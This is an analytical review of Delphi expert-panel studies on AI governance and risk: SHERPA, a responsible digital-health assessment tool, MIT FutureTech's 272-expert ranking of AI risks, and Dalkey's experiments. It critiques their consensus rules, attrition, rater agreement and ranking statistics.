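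The Delphi results don't favour this way of thinking about AI governance over the simpler explanations, though it may be a good one. We would also expect scattered votes if nobody could revisit the question, the listed items overlapped and each participant could choose only three. The researchers never asked participants about ecosystems or compared a broad definition of AI with a narrow one. One participant did call for "a bigger systems perspective", in a comment about how datasets and algorithms combine.

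Stahl and colleagues also rely on the panel's failure to agree on who should implement the measures and how to judge success. The evidence for this is thin, because an average of only 2.6 people answered these follow-up questions for each measure, and only four answered them for testing methods, the most popular choice. They named global experts, governments, the EU, universities, industry and the press. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since experts could design a test, companies could run it and universities could check the results.

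A better test would be one of the follow-up studies that Stahl and colleagues propose, on a narrower subject such as AI in medicine. If experts agreed readily about one kind of medical system but remained divided about AI in general, the breadth of "AI" as a concept would be a plausible cause of the disagreement. The same panel would have to answer the same questions at least twice, or the result would be open to the same doubts.

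### When disagreement is the result

A Delphi study does not have to aim for consensus. Linstone and Turoff define the method as a way of structuring communication so that a group can deal with a complex problem, and their definition does not mention agreement. *The Delphi Technique*, an overview of the method's variants, describes the policy Delphi as a way to generate the strongest possible opposing views on an issue for policymakers to consider. A policy Delphi can therefore end in disagreement without having failed, provided that it reports participants' positions and their reasons for them.

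The SHERPA study falls short by this standard too. Santiago and colleagues say its main value was in mapping concerns and possible solutions. It did produce a broad catalogue of both, but a catalogue doesn't show who opposes which option, or why. The first round collected some arguments on each side, such as that regulation can be enforced and that technology outpaces it. But in the third round, participants explained only the measures they had chosen. When the researchers asked which measures should not take priority, they got three answers, none about the 15 on the list.

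A policy Delphi on the same subject would have recruited known supporters and opponents of regulation, collected their best arguments and shown each side the other's case before asking for new ratings. It would also have recorded each participant's group, so researchers could see whether industry and civil society had moved closer together. If the two sides still disagreed, policymakers would know whether the dispute was about the value of regulation or the chances of passing it.

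That information would have been useful to SHERPA. Based on its other research, the project decided to recommend stronger EU regulation, an EU agency for AI, impact assessments, ethics standards and ethics officers within organisations. The panel had rated all of these in the second round, and none reached the top 15.

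## A tool for scoring responsible digital health, built with an expert panel

SHERPA asked its experts about AI in general, and asked each question only once. Lehoux, Rocha de Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility*, asked a panel to criticise a draft tool for scoring digital health products, then rewrote it and asked again. The experts reached consensus on only 6 of 22 items in the first round and on 16 of 20 in the second. The low first-round consensus counts a little against the idea that SHERPA's panel disagreed because "AI" is too broad a subject, since digital health products are a narrower one.

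The result is the Responsible DAI Solutions Assessment Tool, where DAI stands for digital health solutions that work with or without AI. An assessor first checks a product against five screening criteria, including published evidence that it is safe and effective. If the product passes, the assessor grades it on up to 14 attributes, such as data governance, from A (a high degree of responsibility) to D (no particular signs of responsibility). The tool defines responsibility through four premises, one of which is that responsibility depends on where people use the product.

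### From 40 principles to a first draft

Lehoux and colleagues started from an older tool for health innovations of every kind, from menstrual cups to implanted defibrillators. Silva, Lefebvre and colleagues (2020), in *Fostering Responsible Innovation in Health*, had tested it on 25 innovations. The tool's nine attributes include health inequalities, the maker's business model and environmental harm, but none deals specifically with managing data.

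To find what else was missing, the researchers reviewed 56 existing tools for responsible digital products, 44 of them from outside the academic literature. The developers of 82 per cent of these tools had not explained their methods, and none had reported checking the quality of the result. The 56 tools contained 40 distinct principles, but more than half of the tools left out 21 of them.

In the first phase, concept mapping, the team organized these principles. Two researchers coded each principle using the definition its authors gave, and the team compared how often tools from universities, governments and businesses relied on it. Four researchers then separately assigned every principle to a premise, a screening criterion or an attribute, and settled the result by discussion. Some principles fitted an existing attribute. The team merged others that overlapped, such as fairness and antidiscrimination.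 The rest led to three new attributes: human agency, data governance and interoperability (how smoothly a product works with its users' other systems). The team also split frugality (giving more people more value with fewer resources) and eco-responsibility into separate attributes for software and hardware.

At this stage the researchers decided which principles a product must satisfy to be scored at all and which would only affect its grades.

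### Two rounds of criticism

For the second phase, an e-Delphi, Lehoux and colleagues sent 799 invitations, 755 of them to people who had written documents screened for the review. Twenty-six people completed the first round. Twenty-one of the 26 worked in higher education and only one in a health care facility, although the tool is meant for clinicians. None was based in Africa or South America, although software scores higher on one attribute if it suits places with poor internet connections.

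The panel rated only the parts that were new or specific to digital products, because an earlier panel had already reviewed the rest. Each of the 22 items had a five-point scale and a comment box. For premises and attributes, the researchers asked separately about importance and clarity, so they could tell what kind of revision an item needed. For example, 92 per cent of respondents rated the premise about context of use as important, but only 46 per cent found it clear. A single agreement rating, as in the e-Delphi by Seringa and colleagues, could not have shown whether respondents objected to an idea or to its wording.

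Panellists left 224 comments in the first round. Three researchers sorted them independently and then agreed on changes. The table shows the share of respondents who chose 4 or 5 for some of the items.

| Item | Round 1 | Round 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of use: clear? | 46% | 100% | New wording passed |
| Product not yet available to users: applicable as a reason for exclusion? | 50% | 93% | New wording passed |
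| Human agency: clear? | 69% | 83% | Passed, but redefined after the rater test |
| Interoperability: clear? | 69% | 75% | Renamed and kept without consensus |
| Determinants of health: clear? | 73% | 70% | Kept without consensus |
| Non-disclosure of key risks: applicable as a reason for exclusion? | 65% | 71% | Kept without consensus |
| "AI for good" is not automatically responsible: important? | 62% | – | Withdrawn |
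| Relevance of digitalisation: applicable? | 65% | – | Withdrawn |
| Products should tangibly improve current processes: important? | – | 100% | Added after round 1 |

The researchers considered both the scores and the comments when deciding which criteria to keep. They withdrew the criterion on the relevance of digitalisation, which scored 65 per cent, but kept the one on availability, which scored 50 per cent. This is reasonable, but it means that the final list reflects their judgement as well as the panel's. The new premise about tangible improvements seems to preserve part of the idea behind the withdrawn criterion.

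Round 2 had 20 items, of which 13 were revised from earlier ones and seven were new, including the grading scales for five attributes. Lehoux and colleagues report consensus on 22 of 26 items overall (85 per cent), excluding the three items about the withdrawn premise and criterion. Counting those three would give 22 of 29 (76 per cent). The published figure fairly describes what remained in the tool, but it is a less fair measure of how often the panel agreed with the researchers' proposals.

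The four items that failed in round 2 were about parts that stayed in the tool. The researchers revised the draft again in response to the last 49 comments, but no panel rated the third version.

### One condition decided every item

An item reached consensus if at least 51 per cent of respondents chose 4 or 5, the standard deviation (SD, roughly the typical distance of answers from their average) was at most 1.5, and the IQR was at most 1. Lehoux and colleagues describe using three measures as stricter than the approach in many Delphi studies.

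The IQR condition accounted for most of the exclusions. In round 1, 19 of the 22 items met the first two conditions, but only six of those also met the IQR condition. In round 2, all 20 items met the first two, and the IQR condition removed four. The SD limit of 1.5 never excluded an item. It allows a lot of disagreement, since even a panel split evenly between 1 and 5 would have an SD of only about 2.

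The rule was stricter than its 51 per cent threshold suggests, because it also required the middle half of the answers to stay within one point. Once a quarter of the panel chooses 5, that can happen only if about three quarters choose 4 or 5. The 80 per cent threshold that Seringa and colleagues used would have passed exactly the same items in both rounds. A 75 per cent threshold would have passed two more items in round 2, each with 9 favourable answers out of 12.

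### Why agreement rose

The share of favourable ratings rose for 12 of the 13 items that appeared in both rounds. Better wording could explain this, and so could the feedback, which gave each expert the group's results and comments along with their own answers. The more critical experts may also have dropped out between rounds.

Only 14 people completed round 2, 46 per cent fewer than in round 1. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for clinical trials, describes a Delphi study on oesophageal cancer surgery that lost 15 per cent of its professionals and 17 per cent of its patients between the first two rounds. In the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the median panel had 31 members in the first round and 26 in the last. Lehoux and colleagues nonetheless call their round 2 response rate (14 of 28 invited) high. Some panellists also skipped questions, so each item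 had between 9 and 14 answers, and one person could change a result by 7 to 11 percentage points.

Attrition matters most when it is related to people's opinions. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that people with minority views may be more likely to drop out. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* adds that those who leave may be busier or less invested in the topic, and that researchers seldom report such changes openly.

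Departures alone could arithmetically explain the whole rise for any single item, because none of the 13 items received a larger number of favourable ratings in round 2 than in round 1. For example, twelve people found the premise about context of use clear in the first round, and ten did in the second. For some items, though, this explanation would require an extraordinary coincidence. Support for the availability criterion went from 13 of 26 people to 13 of 14. If nobody had changed their mind, all 12 people who left would have had to be among the 13 who had given it a low rating, so new wording or feedback almost certainly helped. For human agency, where clarity rose from 69 to 83 per cent, losing a few critics would have been enough to produce the rise.

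The importance ratings also give reason to doubt that clearer wording explains everything. The share of panellists who considered interoperability important rose from 73 to 100 per cent, while the share who found it clear rose only from 69 to 75. For the premise about determinants of health, importance rose 24 points and clarity fell 3. The revisions may have changed what these items meant, or the remaining panellists may have been more sympathetic to them from the start.

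The mix of disciplines changed too. Social and health scientists made up 12 of the 26 experts in round 1 and 10 of the 14 in round 2. The number of engineers, computer scientists and others in technical fields fell from five to two, and the number from business, administration and law fell from six to two. Schifano and Niederberger report that homogeneous panels generally reach consensus on more points than mixed ones, so this shift could have raised agreement by itself. In round 2, at most two people from technical fields judged whether the scale for energy-efficient programming was appropriate.

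The researchers could have checked whether the critics had left by comparing the first-round ratings of the experts who left with those of the experts who stayed. They knew who had given each rating, because they sent each expert their own answers. The protocol for *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* calls for a comparison of this kind, and for inviting everyone to round 2 whether or not they completed round 1. Lehoux and colleagues' article gives no such comparison, so the size of each effect is unknown.

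### Two raters and 25 products

In the third phase, two researchers applied the tool to 25 digital health products, 13 of which used AI. The sample included a system that screens for diabetic eye disease and a virtual reality treatment for chronic back pain. Measuring agreement between raters shows whether people applying a definition reach the same grade, which a panel's opinion of the definition cannot show.

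Human agency is the best example. Its scale describes four ways a product can support patients and clinicians: helping them understand its output, letting them discuss the implications with staff, leaving them free to override it, and giving them a way to appeal or seek redress. In round 2 of the e-Delphi, 10 of 12 experts found the definition clear and 11 of 13 found the scale appropriate. But the two raters reached only moderate agreement when they applied the attribute to actual products. After the team rewrote the definition and repeated the test, agreement was almost complete.

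The second test was easy, however, because both raters, Lysanne Rivard and Robson Rocha de Oliveira, had helped create the tool. They had coded the 40 principles and sorted the panel's comments, and by the second test they presumably knew where their first scores had differed. Lehoux and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose the raters or products at random and that the tool's reliability depends on raters who know it well.

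The raters also worked from the same prepared extracts from developers' websites. Start-ups tended to publish less than large firms, so Lehoux filled the gaps with text adapted from other developers' sites. This let the raters score every attribute for all 25 products, but some of the grades do not describe a real product. It also removed the problem of missing information, which assessors will often face. In the test of the older tool, Silva and colleagues found information on eco-responsibility for fewer than half of the innovations, and for 64 per cent of the sample the sources were too weak for a meaningful overall score.

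To measure agreement, Lehoux and colleagues used Gwet's coefficient, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa, the more familiar measure, has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. Suppose two raters check 25 products against a yes-or-no criterion. Both pass 23, and each rejects one product that the other passes, so they agree on 92 per cent. Because both raters pass nearly everything, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is also about 92 per cent, which gives a score of −0.04. Gwet's estimate is about 8 per cent, which gives 0.91. The choice of measure can also affect the conclusion with real data. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one set of personality disorder diagnoses scored 0.565 on kappa, conventionally labelled "moderate", and 0.757 on Gwet's coefficient,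 or "substantial".

Gwet's coefficient is a sensible choice when most products fall into one category, but Silva and colleagues concede that it tends to give "more liberal estimates" than other measures. Lehoux and colleagues used its basic form for the screening criteria. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) consider the verbal labels designed for kappa inappropriate for that form. Lehoux and colleagues applied those labels throughout, and described agreement on all five attributes tested as "almost perfect", with coefficients from 0.84 to 0.99.

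For the attributes, they used a weighted form that gives partial credit when two grades are close. With the older tool's points (5 for an A, 4 for a B, 2 for a C and 1 for a D), a pair of grades counts as 94 per cent agreement if they are A and B, and 75 per cent if they are B and C. The published percentages and standard errors imply that the raters gave different grades to 9 of the 25 products on software frugality, although the reported agreement is 94 per cent. They also imply different grades for 7 products on interoperability, 6 on data governance, 2 on the revised human agency attribute and 1 on software eco-responsibility.

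Most of these differences were a single grade, which hardly affects an average over many attributes. But they would matter to a hospital that required at least a B. Five of the nine disagreements on frugality appear to have been between a B and a C, so the two raters would have disagreed on whether a fifth of the products met that requirement.

### Must-have criteria and graded attributes

A high grade on one attribute can make up for a low grade on another. In the older tool, the overall score is the average of nine equally weighted attributes, so a product with seven As and two Ds scores 4.1 and still falls in the top band, which means that "almost all" responsibility features are present. High grades cannot make up for failing a must-have criterion. Six of the 25 innovations that Silva and colleagues tested failed the screening, three because they were unavailable where their intended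 users lived and three because their makers had behaved irresponsibly.

Screening suits conditions that people are unwilling to trade away. A low price does not make up for an unsafe device, and checking safety first saves the work of grading a product that nobody should buy. However, one mistaken "no" can exclude a good product, so there is reason to require stronger agreement on a must-have criterion than on an attribute, both about whether to include it and about how to apply it.

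The criterion on non-disclosure of key risks falls short on both applicability and agreement between raters. Only 10 of 14 experts rated it as applicable in round 2, and the two raters disagreed about 2 of the 13 AI products on the part about bias. The criterion can still exclude a product. It asks whether the developer refrains from selling user data, states its security and privacy measures and, for AI products, explains how it reduced bias in the training data. A developer with a biased model could pass the last part by publishing a well-written statement, while one that had tested its model thoroughly but published nothing would fail. Lehoux and colleagues accept that developers' own documents are weak evidence, but they want the criterion to push developers to make public commitments that others can hold them to. That aim is defensible, though it makes the criterion more a test of openness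 than of safety.

Importance ratings cannot show which features should be must-haves. In the first round, 96 per cent of the panel rated human agency and data governance as important, a higher share than rated any screening criterion as applicable. Yet the tool grades both instead of using them to screen products. A product that gives doctors no way to override it and patients no way to appeal could therefore get a D for human agency and still have a valid overall score.

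The researchers had made this division during concept mapping, and their rating questions did not cover which attributes should be must-haves. Seringa and colleagues' proposed minimum requirements have a similar gap, because people can all want a feature and still accept a system without it. A hospital could ask its stakeholders directly whether they would accept a system that lacked a given feature, however good it was otherwise. A patient and an administrator might both rate appeals 8 out of 9 for importance but disagree about whether to accept a system without them.

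### Later use

No independent team appears to have published a test of the tool. In April 2026, the journal's page for *A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility* listed four citing works, none of which seems to apply it. *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts* (Jacob, Brasier and colleagues, 2025) reviews evaluation frameworks for clinical AI. *To What Extent Can Digital Health Technologies Comply With the Principles* (Alami, Lehoux and colleagues, 2024) draws on 29 interviews at a large Canadian hospital about the older framework. The interviews suggest some obstacles to using any such tool. Hospitals need money and staff with expertise in subjects such as environmental sustainability, and their usual assessments focus on effectiveness, safety and cost.

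A more recent framework includes something close to the criterion that Lehoux and colleagues withdrew. In *A Responsible AI Readiness Framework for Digital Self-Management Platforms*, Kang, Lee and Gim (2026) first ask whether a product needs AI at all, and then assess eight domains, including safety, equity and environmental stewardship. They illustrate the framework with a rule-based platform for people with acid reflux.

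The most informative next test of Lehoux and colleagues' tool would use clinicians who had no part in designing it. Two teams could separately search for evidence on the same 25 products, starting from the product names, and leave blanks where developers had published nothing. The agreement between their scores would show how consistently a hospital could expect its own staff to use the tool.

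## A Delphi study in which 272 experts ranked AI risks

Lehoux and colleagues asked their panel which features make a digital health product responsible. Another way to set priorities is to identify the worst harms that such features should prevent. The research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland did this in late 2025 in a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts. MIT Sloan announced in *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the experts had judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years.

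This panel was several times the size of SHERPA's, and its members could revise their answers.

### Recruitment, rounds and missing answers

The researchers invited 826 people who were in their database or recommended by colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants joined through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. All participants needed at least two years of relevant work experience or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk.

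Of the 272 experts, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds, and at least 51 of those 214 must have come through the networks or the public form. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried about them than other experts. Of the 227 participants whose type of employer was recorded, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at companies building the most advanced AI. The panel therefore had few members from the groups it later assigned the most responsibility.

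Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, an average of about eight each. The number of experts per risk ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Experts could also answer "don't know" on vulnerability and responsibility.

In the second and third rounds, participants saw histograms of the panel's answers, other experts' comments, and summaries of those comments, at least some of them written by an AI model. The questionnaire already contained each person's earlier answers, which saved a lot of work but also made leaving a rating unchanged the easiest option. Some experts changed their minds. One raised the education sector's vulnerability to problems between interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" after reading the comments. Another kept rating every actor as highly vulnerable to false information, saying, "It may not be consensus,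 but I stand by my rating."

The researchers give no overall measure of how far ratings moved between rounds. They also do not say whether the final averages include the earlier answers of the 58 experts who dropped out.

### Dividing 100 points among five levels of harm

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to estimate how likely each level was to occur between 2025 and 2030. The rubric in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* defines the levels for ten kinds of harm. The table shows the levels for two of them.

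| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

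If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied. They answered once assuming "business as usual", with no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments.

Dividing points lets experts express uncertainty that a single rating would hide. An expert who thinks a risk will probably cause negligible harm but could be catastrophic can give 80 points to the first outcome and 20 to the second. On an ordinary five-point scale, the same expert would have to ignore one of these outcomes or choose a middle level they don't expect.

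To rank the risks, the researchers turned each set of points into a mean severity. In the example in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives the five levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points, so the mean is

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55.

This average loses much of the information the experts supplied. It treats the steps between levels as equal, although each financial threshold is at least a hundred times the one before. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm has a mean of 3, as does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. The first would cost at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion.

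### What order the top five support

| Risk | Experts in the area | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | About 22% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 17% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18% | 11% |
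| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 13% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and self-replication that could help an AI system, or someone misusing it, cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems.

The five mean severities are almost identical. False information would have tied for first place if the average expert had moved five of their 100 points for it up one level. The chances of catastrophe differ more, and ranking the risks by them gives a different order. Competitive dynamics falls behind weapons and power centralisation, and AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's), with a chance of about 17 per cent, replaces false information in the top five.

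Even these differences are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, 12.1 to 24.8 for power centralisation, 12.0 to 21.6 for competitive dynamics and 8.9 to 18.1 for false information. Two risks can still differ when their intervals overlap, especially if some of the same experts rated both. As a rough check, the gap between weapons and false information is about twice its standard error if we treat the two groups of experts as independent. The data therefore give some support for ranking weapons, and probably dangerous capabilities, above false information, but hardly any for ordering the rest.

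The intervals show only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction. The researchers note that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

An average of 22 per cent also doesn't mean that a typical expert gave that answer. If four fifths of the panel had said 5 per cent and the rest 90 per cent, the average would have been the same. This matters because the researchers found that the experts' sharpest disagreement about severity was over how likely a catastrophe was. The finding that experts gave 18 risks a chance above 10 per cent is also based on averages, and medians would have shown whether most of the panel agreed with it.

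MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warn against combining the probabilities of the 18 risks, because the categories overlap. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. But if a company rushed out a model that criminals then used to disable several countries' power grids, experts could count the same disaster under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. The risks are also not separate problems, because one can cause others. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, who calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

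### What counted as a catastrophe

After six experts tested the questionnaire, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left no level for a $50 billion loss, and one panellist asked where to put one.

The question also left unclear whether experts should judge single events or add up five years of losses. One panellist wrote that AI-enabled scams had already passed the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently dividing $100 billion by five. On that reading, a catastrophe from fraud is nearly certain, but an expert who pictured a single enormous fraud could reasonably have put the chance near zero. The average would mix both kinds of answer.

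Another panellist pointed out that the rubric counts losses without subtracting gains. If a million software engineers who had earned $100,000 each spent a year out of work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic even if AI had made society richer overall. Objections like this make it hard to interpret the estimate for inequality and unemployment, one of the five risks whose average chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent with pragmatic mitigations.

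The researchers acknowledge that the same severity level may not be equally bad for every kind of harm. For example, the rubric places permanent authoritarian rule beside a million deaths, though its severity might be closer to that of a hundred million. Experts also used the highest level that applied, so a risk could be rated "catastrophic" through whichever kind of harm had the most lenient definition.

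The researchers kept the second scenario vague because they feared that a specific budget or policy would anchor people's answers. They accept that experts probably imagined different measures. One panellist had in mind takedowns and labels showing where content came from, while another assumed controls on computing power and mandatory testing before release. Mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk. Such similar reductions could mean that experts applied much the same discount to everything. One panellist suspected this and asked how much cognitive bias was behind shifts of "a round number like 5-10%".

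Environmental harm tied with dangerous capabilities and weapons in this scenario, at 12 per cent. Only 34 experts had claimed expertise in environmental harm, so its ranking is less reliable than the other two.

### How another question changed the order

The researchers also asked everyone to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 each). Loss of consensus reality means that people no longer share a basic set of facts. Competitive dynamics and false information, both in the top five by severity, were not among these five.

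Overreliance and unsafe use moved furthest of the examples that the researchers discuss. It ranked 8th among the top concerns but 20th by severity.

Differences other than the question's wording may also have contributed to this. Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, whereas everyone could choose any risk as a top concern. The answer format also changed, from dividing points to picking three items. The researchers suggest that experts may have chosen well-publicised risks outside their field, or cared about things the severity rubric missed.

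The comments support the second explanation, at least for some experts, who were choosing where extra attention would do the most good rather than predicting the worst harm. One chose overreliance because it develops silently and is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it, which a rubric limited to harm up to 2030 doesn't take into account. The same expert left out likely harms, such as privacy breaches, that governments and companies would probably bring under control. Another chose loss of human agency partly because they expected others to neglect it.

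The researchers could test the two explanations by comparing each person's top three with that person's severity ratings. If overreliance were a common choice among people who rated it less severe than other risks, lack of expertise could not be the whole explanation.

The top-concern votes are also close. The published percentages are consistent with 213 respondents, about the number who finished the study, so only four votes separated second place from fifth. MIT FutureTech's *Severity & Concern* lets visitors sort the risks by chance of catastrophe, mean severity or level of concern. Offering several rankings is more honest than publishing only one, though users must decide which ranking suits their decision.

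### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Experts also rated seven types of actor from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defined vulnerability as exposure to a risk combined with sensitivity to its effects, and responsibility as a combination of an obligation to act, the ability to act and a part in causing the harm.

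Users and affected members of the public had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but the public's responsibility ratings were mostly 2 or 3. Experts assigned responsibility mainly to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies), whose median ratings were 4 or 5 for most risks. Experts also rated 14 sectors of the economy and considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

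The researchers point out that this division is normal in other industries. In aviation, for example, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing the aircraft failures that harm passengers. But the researchers argue that AI still lacks most of the enforcement and liability rules that give those responsible a reason to act.

Combining three ideas in one rating made some of the disagreement hard to interpret. One panellist rated governance actors as only minimally responsible for fraud, arguing that judges are not responsible for crimes. Another, writing about unequal performance across groups, rated these actors as highly responsible because only they can set binding standards. The first was thinking about who causes the harm and the second about who has the power to prevent it, so they may not disagree. Separate questions about who could act and who should act would have shown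 this, and the researchers list the lack of such questions as a limitation.

### Why agreement was rare in the middle

For these ratings, a panel reached consensus on an item if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and enough answers were exactly on it. The second threshold is more than 60 per cent in the main text but more than 50 per cent in the supplement.

Experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of the pairs of actor and risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. That is probably true, but part of the contrast comes from how medians work. On a five-point scale, the median can be 5 only if about half the panel chooses 5, so such an item has nearly met the supplement's second condition. A median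 of 3 doesn't require so many experts to choose the same answer. If 40 experts choose 1 or 2, 20 choose 3 and 40 choose 4 or 5, the median is 3 although only a fifth of the panel chose it.

The 90 per cent condition, by contrast, is easier to meet when the median is 3, because three of the five possible answers are within one point of 3 and only two are within one point of 5. The middle items failed anyway, which suggests real disagreement among the experts about many of them. A median of "moderately vulnerable" may therefore describe a view that few panellists held.

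More evidence could settle some of these disagreements. The researchers consider disputes about vulnerability largely factual, but they think disputes about responsibility, such as how much blame belongs to a company that only rents out computing power, depend largely on values.

Some panellists took "AI welfare and rights" to mean harm to AI systems that might be able to suffer, while others took it to mean harm to people who wrongly believe that AI systems can suffer. The list of actors did not include AI systems as possible victims. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant. However, they count it when they report that all 24 risks kept at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Lehoux and colleagues rewrote unclear items between rounds. Doing the same here would have made the rounds harder to compare,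 but it could have split the item into two questions that panellists were able to answer.

### From ranked risks to ranked requirements

A hospital cannot turn this ranking directly into a list of requirements. Suppose biased results from its diagnostic system harm 100 patients a year, and doctors' excessive trust in the system harms 10. Testing for bias would protect two of the 100, while training doctors would protect five of the 10. If both cost the same, training should come first, even though bias is the far larger risk.

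To rank requirements, stakeholders therefore need to judge how much each measure would reduce a risk, what it would cost, and what side effects it would have, such as slower work. They also need to know who can carry it out. A hospital, for example, can train its doctors but cannot stop a race between AI developers. A single measure may also reduce several risks, in which case ranking the risks separately understates its value.

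The experts were not asked about the cost or effectiveness of particular measures. The difference between the study's two scenarios doesn't show either, because nobody specified the pragmatic mitigations. The researchers propose a further Delphi study of effectiveness and tractability. It would need concrete measures, such as "test error rates for each patient group before every update", and panellists who have tried to implement them. Patients would also need a say in how to weigh the burdens that fall on them.

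According to MIT Sloan, the researchers next plan to examine whether companies' responses are "proportionate to the level of concern experts have expressed". That standard could mislead, because a company that spent most of its safety budget on a moderate risk with a cheap and reliable remedy would score badly even if the money prevented more harm there than it could anywhere else.

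## Experiments on whether Delphi rounds improve judgement

The experts who ranked AI risks could see one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds, during which a fifth of the panel dropped out. Repeated rounds are worth the time and the dropouts only if they improve the answers. The usual argument is that panellists learn from one another without the social pressure of a meeting. People who know little are supposed to reconsider when they see that they are far from the group, while people who know more keep their answers.

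Researchers can test whether Delphi rounds improve judgement by asking questions with known answers and checking whether the group gets closer to the truth from one round to the next. Dalkey and Helmer's bomb study could not test this because nobody knew the right number and no second group made estimates without feedback.

### Dalkey's almanac questions

In Dalkey's 1968 tests, groups of 11 to 30 students estimated figures such as the number of suicides reported in the United States in 1967. They then saw their group's median and quartiles (the limits of the middle half of the answers) and estimated again. The table gives the number of questions on which the group's median moved closer to the truth, stayed the same or moved further from it.

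| What happened between the two answers | Closer | Same | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students saw the group's answers (all groups) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| A day passed without feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Half an hour passed without feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Students who had already had feedback discussed the questions in twos and threes | 9 | 3 | 8 |

When feedback changed the median, the new median was better 64 per cent of the time, and none of the eleven groups had more answers get worse than get better. A second attempt without feedback did not help, which suggests that the students gained from seeing the group's answers and not just from time to think. The evidence for this is thin, though. When the group that had waited a day saw its median before a third attempt, six answers improved and six got worse.

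Dalkey also compared Delphi with meetings. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered 20 questions, half by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire groups were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion groups on seven. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. Dalkey cites a more lopsided result from a study by Campbell, in which Delphi groups forecast 13 of 16 economic indicators more accurately than comparison groups, which did better on two. But the comparison groups could work however they liked, so the study did not specifically test Delphi against meetings.

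### Informed holdouts or conformity

Dalkey called the students who kept their answers "holdouts" and those who changed them "swingers". The holdouts tended to be more accurate in the first round. When the swingers moved towards the group's average, they pulled that average towards the holdouts, and so usually towards the truth.

The same process makes the group less accurate if the less-informed people are the ones who keep their answers. Suppose researchers at a hospital ask five people what percentage of a system's alerts are false, and the true figure is 40. The researchers show everyone the average of the first answers, 25. In one possible second round, the two best-informed people keep their answers and the others move to 25. In another, the two best-informed people move to 25 and the others keep their answers.

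| | Answers | Range | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10, 15, 20, 38, 42 | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| Round 2, best-informed hold out | 25, 25, 25, 38, 42 | 17 | 31 | 9 |
| Round 2, best-informed give way | 10, 15, 20, 25, 25 | 15 | 19 | 21 |

The range roughly halves whether or not the error grows, and it shrinks slightly more when the error does grow. Researchers who didn't know the true figure would see a panel approaching consensus in both cases.

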